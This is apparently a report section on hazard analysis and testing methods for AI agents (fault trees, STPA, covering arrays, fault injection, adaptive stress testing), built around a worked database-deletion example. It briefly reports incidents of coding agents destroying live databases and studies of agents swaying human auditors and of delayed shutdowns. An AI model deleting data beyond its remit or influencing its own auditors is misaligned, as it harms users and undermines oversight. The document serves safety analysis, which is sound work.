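Tests without failures are more informative when engineers also understand the design. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list reply to Kalra and Paddock's argument, objects that nobody would develop a car without first taking many precautions. The more realistic question is how much confidence test driving adds to what those precautions already justify. The reply concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove.

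Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers have examined a system thoroughly and are 95% confident that it has no faults, then after n hours without failure they can expect it to run for about another 10n. Without that prior confidence, they would have only an even chance of another n. Engineers can also build up the evidence in stages. If a new aircraft type will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing without failure are enough to begin, and the first year's experience then supports the next. Koopman accepts this method when there is justified confidence beforehand, but rejects it when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with Koopman that early users bear more of the risk.

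For AI systems, the hard part is justifying the initial 95% confidence. Aircraft engineers get it from a nearly complete understanding of how a system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine-learned components. They recommend surrounding such a component with simpler guards that engineers can analyse, so that less depends on the model. This works best where a guard can check the model's output against a clear rule, such as a speed limit. A guard that must recognise a pedestrian usually needs machine learning itself, so engineers have to justify their confidence in it too.

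## Finding dangerous combinations by analysing the design

Random testing would probably miss a rare combination that deletes a customer's database. But an engineer who knows how a system's parts fit together can look for such combinations in its design before it runs.

In one possible design, a coding agent can change a company's live database. A second model reviews any command that would delete data, and a person then approves or rejects it. If a bad command still gets through, the company can restore the data from a nightly backup. Similar systems have failed. Mallett reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026) that an agent in the programming tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), Antipov describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a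 test one, and backups restored only part of the data.

### One part at a time

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail, with the causes and effects of each failure. They then score each failure for severity, likelihood and chance of detection, and combine the scores into a priority number (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, 2015).

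This can make the database seem safer than it is. If the reviewing model passes a bad command, the approver can still reject it. If the approver misses it too, the company can restore the backup. If a backup fails, the company loses no data as long as the database is intact. Each failure looks tolerable because the analyst assumes that the other parts work. FMEA is still useful for discovering that a backup can fail unnoticed, but it gives the analyst little reason to consider that failure together with the others.

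### Fault trees and event trees

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with a harm and works back to its causes, joining them with gates. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. The tree ends in basic events, which the analyst doesn't break down further.

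The harm here is the permanent loss of customer data. It requires four things, joined by an AND gate: the agent sends a command that deletes live data, the reviewing model passes it, the person approves it, and the backup is unusable. Each of the first three can happen in two ways. The agent, reviewer or approver may make a mistake of its own (A, R or H), or a configuration file that all three rely on may label the live database as a test one (L). With B for an unusable backup,

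loss = (A or L) and (R or L) and (H or L) and B

The wrong label satisfies all three brackets at once, so this simplifies to

loss = (L and B) or (A and R and H and B)

These are the tree's two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the harm. Because the label is a common cause, the first set needs only two failures, although the design seems to require four. To see how much this matters, suppose the label is wrong in one task in 1,000, each other event has a probability of 1 in 100, and all are independent.

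| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong label and unusable backup | 0.001 × 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Three separate mistakes and unusable backup | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 100 million |

An engineer can test the first set on a copy of the system by labelling the live database as a test database, disabling the latest backup and asking the agent to clear out the test data. The system passes if something stops the deletion. One fix would be to have the reviewing model get the database's identity from the server instead of the shared file.

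An event tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with a first event and adds a branch wherever a safeguard may succeed or fail. The probability at each branch has to account for everything that has already happened. If the agent makes a mistake of its own, the reviewer or the approver may catch it, and if neither does, the backup may still save the data. All three fail one time in a million. If the first event is a wrong label, the reviewer and approver both pass the command and only the backup remains, so the chance of losing the data is 1 in 100. An analyst who gave the reviewer and approver the same success rates in both trees would underestimate the second risk by a factor of 10,000.

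*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Breaking an accident into smaller events and combining their probabilities is called probabilistic risk assessment.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

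Leveson began developing System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in 2004, partly to deal with accidents in which no component fails. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, issues commands and receives feedback. It acts on information about whatever it controls, which may be wrong or out of date. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method in four steps, which apply to the database as follows.

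The first step is to define the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable, here the permanent loss of customer data. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that the agent deletes data that has no current copy. The corresponding safety constraint is that the agent must not delete data unless a current copy exists.

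**2. Draw the control structure.** The approver controls the agent by approving or rejecting its requests, and the agent controls the database by sending it commands. As feedback, the agent receives the database's replies, and the approver sees the agent's request and the reviewing model's verdict. Another program copies the database every night at midnight.

**3. The analyst lists the unsafe control actions** by considering four ways each command could be unsafe. The table shows these four ways for the approval of a deletion.

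| How the command is unsafe | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody gives it | The approver ignores a request to delete old logs, the disk fills up and the next backup fails |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The approver lets the agent delete live customer data |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The approver answers after the data have changed |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | One approval stays valid and covers later deletions too |

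**The fourth step is to find the scenarios behind them.** The case in the third row could happen like this. At 9 a.m. the agent finds an empty table in the database and asks to delete it, and the reviewing model confirms that the table is empty. At noon another team begins storing orders in the table. The approver, who has been in meetings, says yes at 2 p.m. The agent deletes the table, and the company loses two hours of orders because the last backup ran at midnight.

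No component failed in this scenario. The agent and reviewer were right about the table when they checked it, the approver relied on accurate reports, and the backup ran on schedule. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also notes that a control loop can produce an unsafe action while every component in it works properly. An analyst could add the late approval to a fault tree, but someone listing component failures would have little reason to think of it. STPA's prompt about timing leads the analyst to it almost directly.

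To test this, an engineer has the agent ask to delete an empty table, adds some rows during a five-hour delay, and then approves the request. The system passes if it checks the table again and refuses to delete it.

### What analysts have found in AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three systems: an alert for sepsis in premature babies, a program that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Many of the problems it identifies arise between the model and the people around it. The sepsis alert officially only advises doctors, but it in effect controls their decisions if the hospital makes its use compulsory. Developers of image models often use datasets that another group collected earlier, and the two groups have no way to give each other feedback.

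Rismani and colleagues also had to add a kind of scenario that traditional STPA rarely covers, in which a system's capabilities change faster than its safeguards because of retraining, an update or a new use. Bloomfield and Rushby cite another study, in which Jatho and colleagues used STPA to find previously unrecognised hazards in a prescription-drug monitoring system and in face recognition for criminal justice.

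Mylius studied an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and can read the company's confidential code. He listed 18 hazards, and some of the scenarios behind them required two conditions at once. In one, a human auditor wrongly clears a suspicious piece of work. This requires a channel through which the agent's output can influence the auditor, and an auditor who is open to persuasion. In another, staff notice a leak but delay the shutdown because they are under pressure to finish important research. Mylius worked from a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. He identified factors that the sketch had left implicit, though the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive.

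Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a coding agent at a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. They set aside FMEA, fault trees and event trees because those methods concentrate on component failures or need a clear triggering event. They used STPA instead and found that the company's procedures could delay an order to shut down an agent until it was too late, even if the person responsible recognised the need for it.

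Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods. They used the first to search the companies' published plans for gaps and found about 50. For example, the documents name someone who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can cut it back. The second method examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. It suggested that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. The approver in the database example has the same weakness. These hazards are plausible, but the study had no operational data to confirm that they occur.

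Analysts also use language models to speed up this work, which adds new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA study of such a tool. The hazards included a report being emailed before validation errors were resolved, and a tampered system description that steers the whole analysis.

### How many hazards each method finds

Few studies compare these methods directly. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran an experiment with 21 students in three groups. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The researchers counted the software safety requirements (rules for preventing hazards) that the groups wrote, not the hazards themselves.

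| Method | Share of requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about a third more requirements than FMEA and took about a quarter longer. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they measure each method's part of the combined output, not how much each method missed. The experiment had only nine sessions, and most of the students had little experience of safety analysis. A fault tree starts from one chosen harm, so a shorter list is expected. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which method is best at finding a rare and serious combination.

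Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also cite a case study by Leveson and colleagues, which compared STPA with a standard aerospace process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, especially ones involving software and people, although Leveson is not a neutral judge of the method. At Google, two engineers spent five months part-time on a pilot study of service reliability. Mylius reports that their analysis found defects and would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if someone had done it at the start. This is encouraging for such a small effort, although the judgment was made in hindsight.

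### Probabilities for new behaviour

The numbers in the database example are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Reid and colleagues note that researchers often disagree even about how to measure a single agent's failure rate. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards by likelihood or severity, because numbers based on public information would look better supported by evidence than they were.

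*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a method in which assessors start from a structured list of the system's features, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. They consider how these features interact and how both competence and incompetence could cause harm. They then trace paths forwards from the features to harms and backwards from harms to the features. Finally, they assign risk bands with written reasons, instead of calculating a single probability from past failures. The written reasons make the assessors' judgments easier to challenge, but the risk bands still depend on those judgments.

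Jackson and colleagues are mainly concerned with deliberate misuse and loss of control, but several of their criticisms apply to accidents too. Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. The number of pairs that could be correlated also grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. Many estimates may be lower bounds, because they cover only some scenarios. The fault tree above, for instance, leaves out the late approval. Nobody can check a model's predictions against catastrophes that have not happened.

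The workshop participants saw value in comparing several imperfect models. Two models may give different estimates of the total risk but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most. In the database example, with the numbers above, the wrong label remains the bigger problem unless it occurs less than once in a million tasks, so the estimate of how often it occurs could be 1,000 times too high without changing the ranking. But if every command that fooled the agent also fooled the reviewer and the approver, the second cut set would be ten times as likely as the first. The case for a better backup holds either way, because the backup appears in both cut sets. Halving the chance that it is unusable halves the total risk, provided that it fails independently of everything else.

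### Imagination and opaque models

Analysts can list only what they can imagine, and Kroll and colleagues warn that a real system can often do more than its designers assumed. STPA's prompts help, but they apply only to the controllers and commands in the diagram. The late approval becomes a loss only because another team can write to the same table, and an analyst who left that team out might miss the danger. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They respond that the method makes these choices visible, so others can challenge them. Having two teams work separately and compare results would also help, though both could overlook the same thing.

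Finding a hazard does not ensure that anyone deals with it. STPA at least links each scenario to a loss and a particular controller, which makes it harder to leave a known problem with nobody responsible for it.

Much of this analysis works even though a learned model has no internal design that an engineer can inspect in the usual sense. The database's fault tree depends only on the agent's password allowing it to send a destructive command, not on why it might send one. Likewise, the late approval would be just as dangerous if a conventional program had made the request.

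Listing everything the agent might do is harder. If it has only a function for deleting one named table, the analyst can examine every command it could send. If it has a general command line and an administrator's password, the list is practically endless, and a more capable model may use commands that the previous one never tried. Narrow permissions therefore make a system easier to analyse as well as safer. Even with narrow permissions, a new model can invalidate the estimates for A and R, so engineers need to revisit the analysis with each upgrade.

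## Testing combinations and injecting faults

A hazard analysis lists conditions that might be dangerous together, but there are usually far too many combinations to test one by one. Twenty on/off conditions have more than a million. Engineers can get around this with a covering array, which is a short list of tests that includes every small combination of conditions at least once. They can also use fault injection, which means causing a component fault on purpose instead of waiting for it to occur by chance.

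### Covering arrays

A system with three on/off settings has eight possible combinations. Four tests are enough to cover every pair of values. In the table, 1 means on and 0 means off, and each row is one test:

| Settings A, B and C | A and B | A and C | B and C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 011 | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 101 | 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 110 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Across these tests, A and B take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11, as do A and C, and B and C. That makes 12 pairs of values to cover, and each test covers three of them. But the array leaves out 111, so it would miss a failure that occurs only when all three settings are on.

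To catch that failure, the tests must cover every 3-way combination, meaning every set of values for any three settings. With only three settings this takes all eight tests, but the saving grows quickly as settings are added. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a word processor with ten formatting options, such as bold and underline, that are each on or off. The options can be set in 1,024 ways, but 13 tests cover every 3-way combination. There are 120 ways to choose three options and eight sets of values for each choice, which makes 960 combinations to cover. Each test covers 120 of them, so eight tests would be enough if none overlapped. Some overlap is unavoidable, which is why there are 13.

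The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to

vᵗ × log n

where n is the number of settings, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the size of the combinations. Adding settings is therefore cheap. A panel of 34 switches has 17 billion combinations, but 33 tests cover every triple. Raising t is expensive. For a phone app with nine settings of three to five values each, 29 tests cover every pair, 137 every triple, 625 every 4-way combination and 9,168 every 6-way combination. Even the last of these is only about 5% of the app's 172,800 configurations.

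In the earlier example of 40 unusual conditions, a tester sampling at random needed about 7.6 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing all 99 harmful triples. A covering array would include every triple in a few dozen tests, because the tester switches the conditions on instead of waiting for them to occur. But about half the conditions would be on in each test. Twenty conditions contain 1,140 triples, about 11 of them harmful, so almost every test would fail and the first failure might hide the others. Switching on only seven conditions at a time would make the results much easier to interpret, but it would take at least 283 tests, about 30% of which would fail. Testing each triple separately would identify every harmful one directly, but it would take 9,880 tests.

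Some combinations are also impossible, such as a browser on an operating system that doesn't support it. A tester can't just delete the tests that contain them, because those tests may be the only ones that cover some valid combinations. Kuhn and colleagues recommend specifying which combinations to exclude when generating the array.

A similar design can test the order of events. Ten events can occur in 3,628,800 orders, but 14 tests are enough to include every ordering of any three of them. The NIST guide describes a system in which people connected five devices to a laptop by hand. The eight steps could be done in about 7,000 valid and distinct orders, and the testers used 19 of them.

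### How many conditions a failure needs

The choice of t matters because covering every pair is of limited use if most failures need four conditions. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 329 error reports from the development of a NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, and found that no failure needed more than four conditions. The table gives the cumulative percentages from the NIST guide, with results from five other kinds of software.

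| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA system | Network security | Collision avoidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 | Not reported |
| 2 or fewer | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 | 53 |
| 3 or fewer | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 | 74 |
| 4 or fewer | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| 5 or fewer | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 or fewer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

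Kuhn notes in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* that researchers planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software, while those in the other five systems arose naturally. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations can be "effectively exhaustive", though it adds "within reason!".

The evidence for this low-order rule is good but somewhat circular, because error reports cover only failures that someone noticed and managed to explain. Of 342 recalls of medical devices with software, only 109 had enough information for the researchers to count the conditions. A failure that needs seven rare conditions is the kind most likely to go unexplained, and so to be missing from the table. On the other hand, some of the browser and server counts may be too high, because the reports were sometimes unclear about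 which conditions mattered and the researchers included the doubtful ones. A few of those failures may have needed fewer than six conditions.

The percentages count failures but don't measure their harm. The 2% of NASA failures that needed four conditions could have been the worst or the most trivial. Failures with a single trigger can be disastrous. Kuhn and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost because its horizontal velocity exceeded that of the earlier Ariane 4.

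There is mixed evidence for the expectation that testing removes the easy failures and leaves those that need more conditions. In the 2004 data, the medical devices were already on sale, yet their failures needed fewer conditions than those of the software still in development. The network-security software, which was also in use, fit the expectation better, as only 17% of its failures in the 2006 data had a single trigger. These are too few systems to say much more.

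These studies all examined conventional software, so none of them establishes the rule for language-model agents, and it may not fully apply to them. The NIST guide suggests that failures need few conditions because few decisions in a program depend on many variables. In a sample of 7,685 branching decisions in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 98% on three or fewer. A language model has no such list of branches, and any word in its prompt can affect the next word it produces. The rule is more plausible for the ordinary code around a model, where Anthropic's serving and caching bugs occurred. A team would have to check whether it holds for the model's own behaviour.

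### Covering arrays for AI systems

For an agent, the settings could include anything that a tester can control and that varies in use. A small test plan might look like this:

| Setting | Values to test |
| --- | --- |
| Model version | Current, candidate |
| Prompt line limiting answer length | Present, absent |
| Tool response | Normal, error, late |
| Saved memory | None, accurate, outdated |
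| Session age | New, idle for ten minutes, idle for two hours |
| Server load | Normal, heavy |

These settings have 216 combinations. Nine tests can cover every pair of values, but covering every triple takes at least 27, because the three settings with three values each have 27 combinations.

This method suits prompt lines particularly well. It can show which lines do harm together, which Anthropic could not learn by removing one line at a time. With ten optional lines, 13 versions of the prompt would cover every combination of present and absent for any three lines.

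Testing is complicated mainly because an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next with identical settings. If a combination makes an agent fail one run in ten, a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, so 27 tests become 783 runs. If it causes a failure only once in 1,000 runs, the total rises to about 80,000. With a covering array, the tester doesn't have to wait for the conditions they control to occur, but still has to repeat each test because the model's output varies by chance. The agent also makes ordinary mistakes unrelated to the combination, so the tester has to compare failure rates instead of reacting to a single failed run.

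*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a benchmark for agents that use tools, scores an agent on whether it succeeds every time it repeats a task. On shopping tasks without injected faults, one agent succeeded in 87.5% of single runs but in both of two runs only 75% of the time. The difference would grow with more repetitions.

Another way to reduce the number of runs is to predict the results for larger combinations. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) did this for image and text classifiers. The researchers altered the inputs in several ways, such as blurring or brightening an image, at several levels of severity. If the alterations acted independently, a model that kept 90%, 80% and 70% of its answers correct under three of them separately would get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, correct under all three. Because alterations often interact, the researchers tested them singly and in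 pairs, then trained a second model on the results to predict combinations of three and four. Across five tasks, the error in the method's overall estimates was below 7%, and it used 60% to 80% fewer model runs.

Predicting the effect of a combination from tests of single changes and pairs works well for estimating average accuracy, but it is poorly suited to finding a rare exception. It could easily miss a switch like the one in the earlier reward-signal example, which happened only when all three changes were made together. Predictions can also be within a few percentage points on average and still miss one disastrous combination.

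Teams that can't run a complete array can at least measure how much of it their existing tests cover. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of scoring 295,624 sets of tests for eight open-source projects. The share of value combinations that a set covers was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults. Scores based on how evenly the tests are spread took less computing. The study is about choosing tests and doesn't address how many conditions must combine to make an agent fail.

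### Forcing a fault

Some conditions are faults that a tester can't simply select from a menu, such as a lost message or a corrupted backup. For a failure that occurs only when a particular fault is present,

probability of failure = probability of the fault × probability of failure given the fault

Injecting a fault sets its probability to 1, so the test measures the probability of failure given that fault. In the database example, a wrong label and an unusable backup coincide on average once in 100,000 tasks. If the tester forces the wrong label, the failure occurs on average once in 100 tasks. If the tester forces both, it occurs on every task, provided that the analysis of the design was right.

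Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, trace fault injection to tools that imitated hardware faults in processors and memory. Later tools included FATE, which tries combinations of failures at the points where software reads and writes data. Gupta traces chaos engineering, in which engineers inject faults into a live service, to Netflix. Its Simian Army tools caused failures in production to check that the service could withstand them. A live service has real load and real users, which may be the other conditions that a dangerous combination needs. But for an agent that can delete data or send messages, testing in a realistic copy of the service is much safer.

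### Faults in an agent's tools

Gupta applied this approach to agents doing 20 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and shopping. The agents used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now far behind the best current models. ReAct agents alternate between reasoning and using tools, and Reflexion agents also write critiques of their own failed attempts. In most fault tests, 15% to 20% of tool calls met a fault, such as a timeout, a refusal because of too many requests, an incomplete reply or a changed data format.

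ReAct recovered from 38 of the 47 explicit errors it encountered, and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Reflexion's extra self-criticism apparently didn't help, and it added more tool calls after each fault. When the test included only one kind of fault, rate-limit errors caused the most failures. Agents failed 5 of 80 runs with these errors and 1 of 80 with timeouts, but chance could easily produce that difference.

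Agents often gave up after a refusal instead of waiting and trying again. A changed data format was more insidious, because it caused errors that carried over into later tool calls. Gupta doesn't report how many failures were silent, with the system carrying on and showing no immediate sign of trouble. The count of faults encountered also leaves out incomplete replies, which an agent may accept as normal.

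### Faults in messages between agents

To measure silent failures, Zhou and colleagues built three arrangements of agents with AutoGen, a framework for connecting them, and ran 100 tasks that included web administration, online shopping and software repair. In the sequential arrangement, a planner instructs a worker, and the worker's evidence passes through a verifier to a final decision-maker. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor delegates the work and checks it. The flat arrangement keeps the sequential chain but also sends the worker's evidence straight to the decision-maker. Each arrangement ran on three models, one from DeepSeek and two from Qwen.

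The researchers injected one fault per run, either by losing a request to the worker or by interfering with the evidence the worker produced. Of the 15,882 runs in which the fault took effect, 80.2% failed. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent, though the rate depended heavily on the fault.

| Injected fault | Share of failures that were silent |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence arrives with parts missing | 76.2% |
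| Evidence arrives with its meaning altered | 26.3% |
| Old evidence arrives again | 10.0% |
| Request never arrives | 2.3% |
| Evidence never arrives, or arrives too late | 0% |

A missing message usually gets noticed because it leaves an agent with nothing to work on, but a few missing fields are easier to overlook. In one task based on Reddit, three required pieces of evidence were missing, and the verifier accepted the rest. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the remaining evidence didn't support it. The high failure rate for incomplete evidence is therefore partly due to this strict scoring, which would be appropriate for an audit but perhaps not for a casual question.

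The arrangement of agents made a bigger difference than the model. The flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of the faulty runs, and the others in just over 3%. Most of this advantage came from the experiment's design, because the direct path carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. A fault that occurred before the paths divided did about the same damage in all three arrangements. In a smaller test, when corruption reached every path, all 18 runs of the flat arrangement failed too. Like other redundant safeguards, the second path can fail from the same cause as the first.

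The extra path also did little to prevent silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones among matched runs with complete records. Because the flat arrangement prevented many of the obvious failures, silent ones made up about half of its failures, compared with about a fifth in the sequential arrangement. An operator who saw fewer alarms could easily overestimate how much safer the system had become.

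In web administration, DeepSeek's agents sometimes lost a tool's reply in the middle of a task, and recovery depended on whether they could get the information again. A later step happened to fetch the data again in 82 of the 110 runs where this occurred, and 74 of those 82 runs succeeded. All 28 runs that did not fetch it again failed. A system can recover deliberately by checking its evidence and requesting a fresh copy, while resending lost messages addresses different faults. In a separate test of these protections, resending messages and removing duplicates fixed 67.9% of 106 failures, and checking the evidence fixed the remaining 32.1%.

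### Several faults at once

Injecting one fault per run can reveal failures caused by that fault combined with ordinary circumstances, but not failures that require two rare faults. To find those, a tester can treat each fault as an on/off setting and use a covering array to choose which faults to inject in each run.

In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) stopped agents at random, garbled their prompts, and garbled the messages between them, first separately and then all together. On a set of software-building tasks, a system of agents called EvoMAC succeeded 73% of the time without faults, and 48%, 52% and 64% of the time under the three kinds of fault separately. If each kind reduced success independently, EvoMAC would succeed about 30% of the time under all three together. The measured rate was 24%, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. Another system, AgentVerse,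 succeeded 26% of the time under all three, while the same calculation predicts 13%.

These averages don't clearly show that the faults made one another worse. They also can't rule out a harmful interaction between two particular faults at a particular moment, which would barely affect an average. The most robust system was the researchers' own, which has agents check one another and replaces any that fail. It succeeded 66% of the time under all the faults, compared with 75% without them.

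Even a mild fault can have a large effect in a long process. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one message by one second in ChatDev, a group of agents that writes software. The runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds. A few slow runs must account for most of the average increase, the pattern the branching model predicts for cascades. But runs of the same task also vary in length by chance, so the delay may not have caused all of the difference.

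### Limits of both methods

Neither method tests a condition that nobody listed, and both can miss a failure if the tester lists the right condition but chooses the wrong values. Claude Code's idle-session bug occurred only after a break of more than an hour. An array with session ages of zero, ten and fifty minutes would have missed it, no matter how many combinations it covered. Kuhn and colleagues describe the common strategy of testing at and just either side of each known limit, for example after 59, 60 and 61 minutes, but the tester has to know that something changes after an hour.

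Both methods can also produce a failure that the tester doesn't recognise. The simplest check is whether the program crashes, but it would miss the silent failures that Zhou and colleagues found. Checking the final answer can also miss errors. In one of their follow-up tests, every run of the flat arrangement succeeded despite the injected faults, yet in 97.2% of the runs at least one agent accepted bad evidence. Those errors did no harm only because a good copy was available elsewhere.

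Testers may also inject faults that rarely happen in practice. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the underlying network in 3,600 runs, and in 36% of them the agents' messages showed none of the effects the researchers were tracking. Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept a corrupted message. Injecting an altered message directly therefore skips protections that would normally stop many network faults, although a bug in the agents' own software could still produce such a message.

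For the same reason, the failure rate in these experiments isn't the failure rate in use. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, 85.5% of runs with incomplete evidence failed. If that fault occurs in one real run in 1,000, it causes about 855 failures per million runs. If it occurs in one run in ten million, it causes one failure in about 12 million runs. The experiment would give the same result in either case. A covering array has this problem too, because it makes rare combinations as common as ordinary ones. To calculate a real rate, a team has to know how often the conditions occur together in use. If the conditions share a cause, the team can't calculate this from their separate frequencies alone.

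## Searching for sequences that end in failure

Covering arrays and fault injection work best when a tester can choose the conditions before a run starts. But many failures happen only when several events occur in a particular order, and ten possible events at each of 20 steps make 10²⁰ sequences. A search program uses the result of each run to decide what to try next. It steers a simulation towards failure step by step, much as a chess program looks for a series of moves that ends in checkmate.

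### Adaptive stress testing

Almost any system will fail if its surroundings are hostile enough. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into another car's lane at the last moment. Such a crash is possible, but engineers learn little from it. The paper's method therefore searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

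It requires a simulator that contains both the system and its surroundings, and an estimate of how likely each disturbance is, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. The search program picks a disturbance at each step and collects rewards:

- During the run, it receives log p for each disturbance, where p is that disturbance's probability.
- At the end, it usually receives 0 if the system failed and −d if it did not, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure.

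Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so likelier sequences earn more. The table shows three invented runs with three disturbances each.

| Probability of each disturbance | Outcome | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Aircraft pass 800 feet apart | −802.1 |
| 0.01 | Near-collision | −13.8 |
| 0.1 | Near-collision | −6.9 |

The penalty for ending without a near-collision is so large that the program first looks for any near-collision, and then for a more likely one. This reward treats all failures as equally bad, but *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) modifies it to account for severity too.

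Lee and colleagues chose the disturbances with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the sequences it has tried:

1. The program starts at the first moment and follows the tree. At each point it either tries a new disturbance or repeats an earlier one, favouring those that led to high rewards or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a point outside the tree, it adds that point and picks the remaining disturbances at random.
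3. It adds up the rewards and updates its estimate of how good each choice along the path was.
4. After a set number of runs, it returns the best sequence it has found.

The search program can work without access to the system's internal state. A simulator generates its random events from numbers called seeds, and the same seeds always reproduce the same run. The search program can therefore choose seeds instead of disturbances, and replay them to return to an earlier point in a run. The researchers needed this because they had only a compiled version of the aircraft software and could not read its internal state.

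### Near-collisions in ACAS X

That software was a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or level off. Lee and colleagues defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each, and found near-collisions in 18. They also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found none.

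Most of the near-collisions had several causes. In one, ACAS X issued a climb instruction, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond. The pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time to recover.

The three-aircraft search exposed a coordination problem that a test with only two aircraft could not have revealed. In ACAS X, pairs of aircraft exchange messages to settle which will climb and which will descend. Normally, an aircraft that gets conflicting messages from two others stays level while they go around it. In rare encounters, all three got conflicting messages, so all three followed the same climb rate and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

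Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the system it was designed to replace, and rewarded the search when only one of them failed. Across 2,700 encounters, they found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 in which only TCAS did. They judged all 28 to be rare in real operation. Developers could use the same method to look for cases where a new version of an agent fails but the old one does not.

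### Adversarial traffic for driverless cars

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars. It replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which disturbances to choose. The network found failures that were more likely to occur, and did so more efficiently than tree search.

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) trained the simulated cars surrounding the vehicle being tested. They found that when these cars drive normally most of the time but make occasional hostile manoeuvres at well-chosen moments, the test needs far fewer miles and its estimates remain unbiased.

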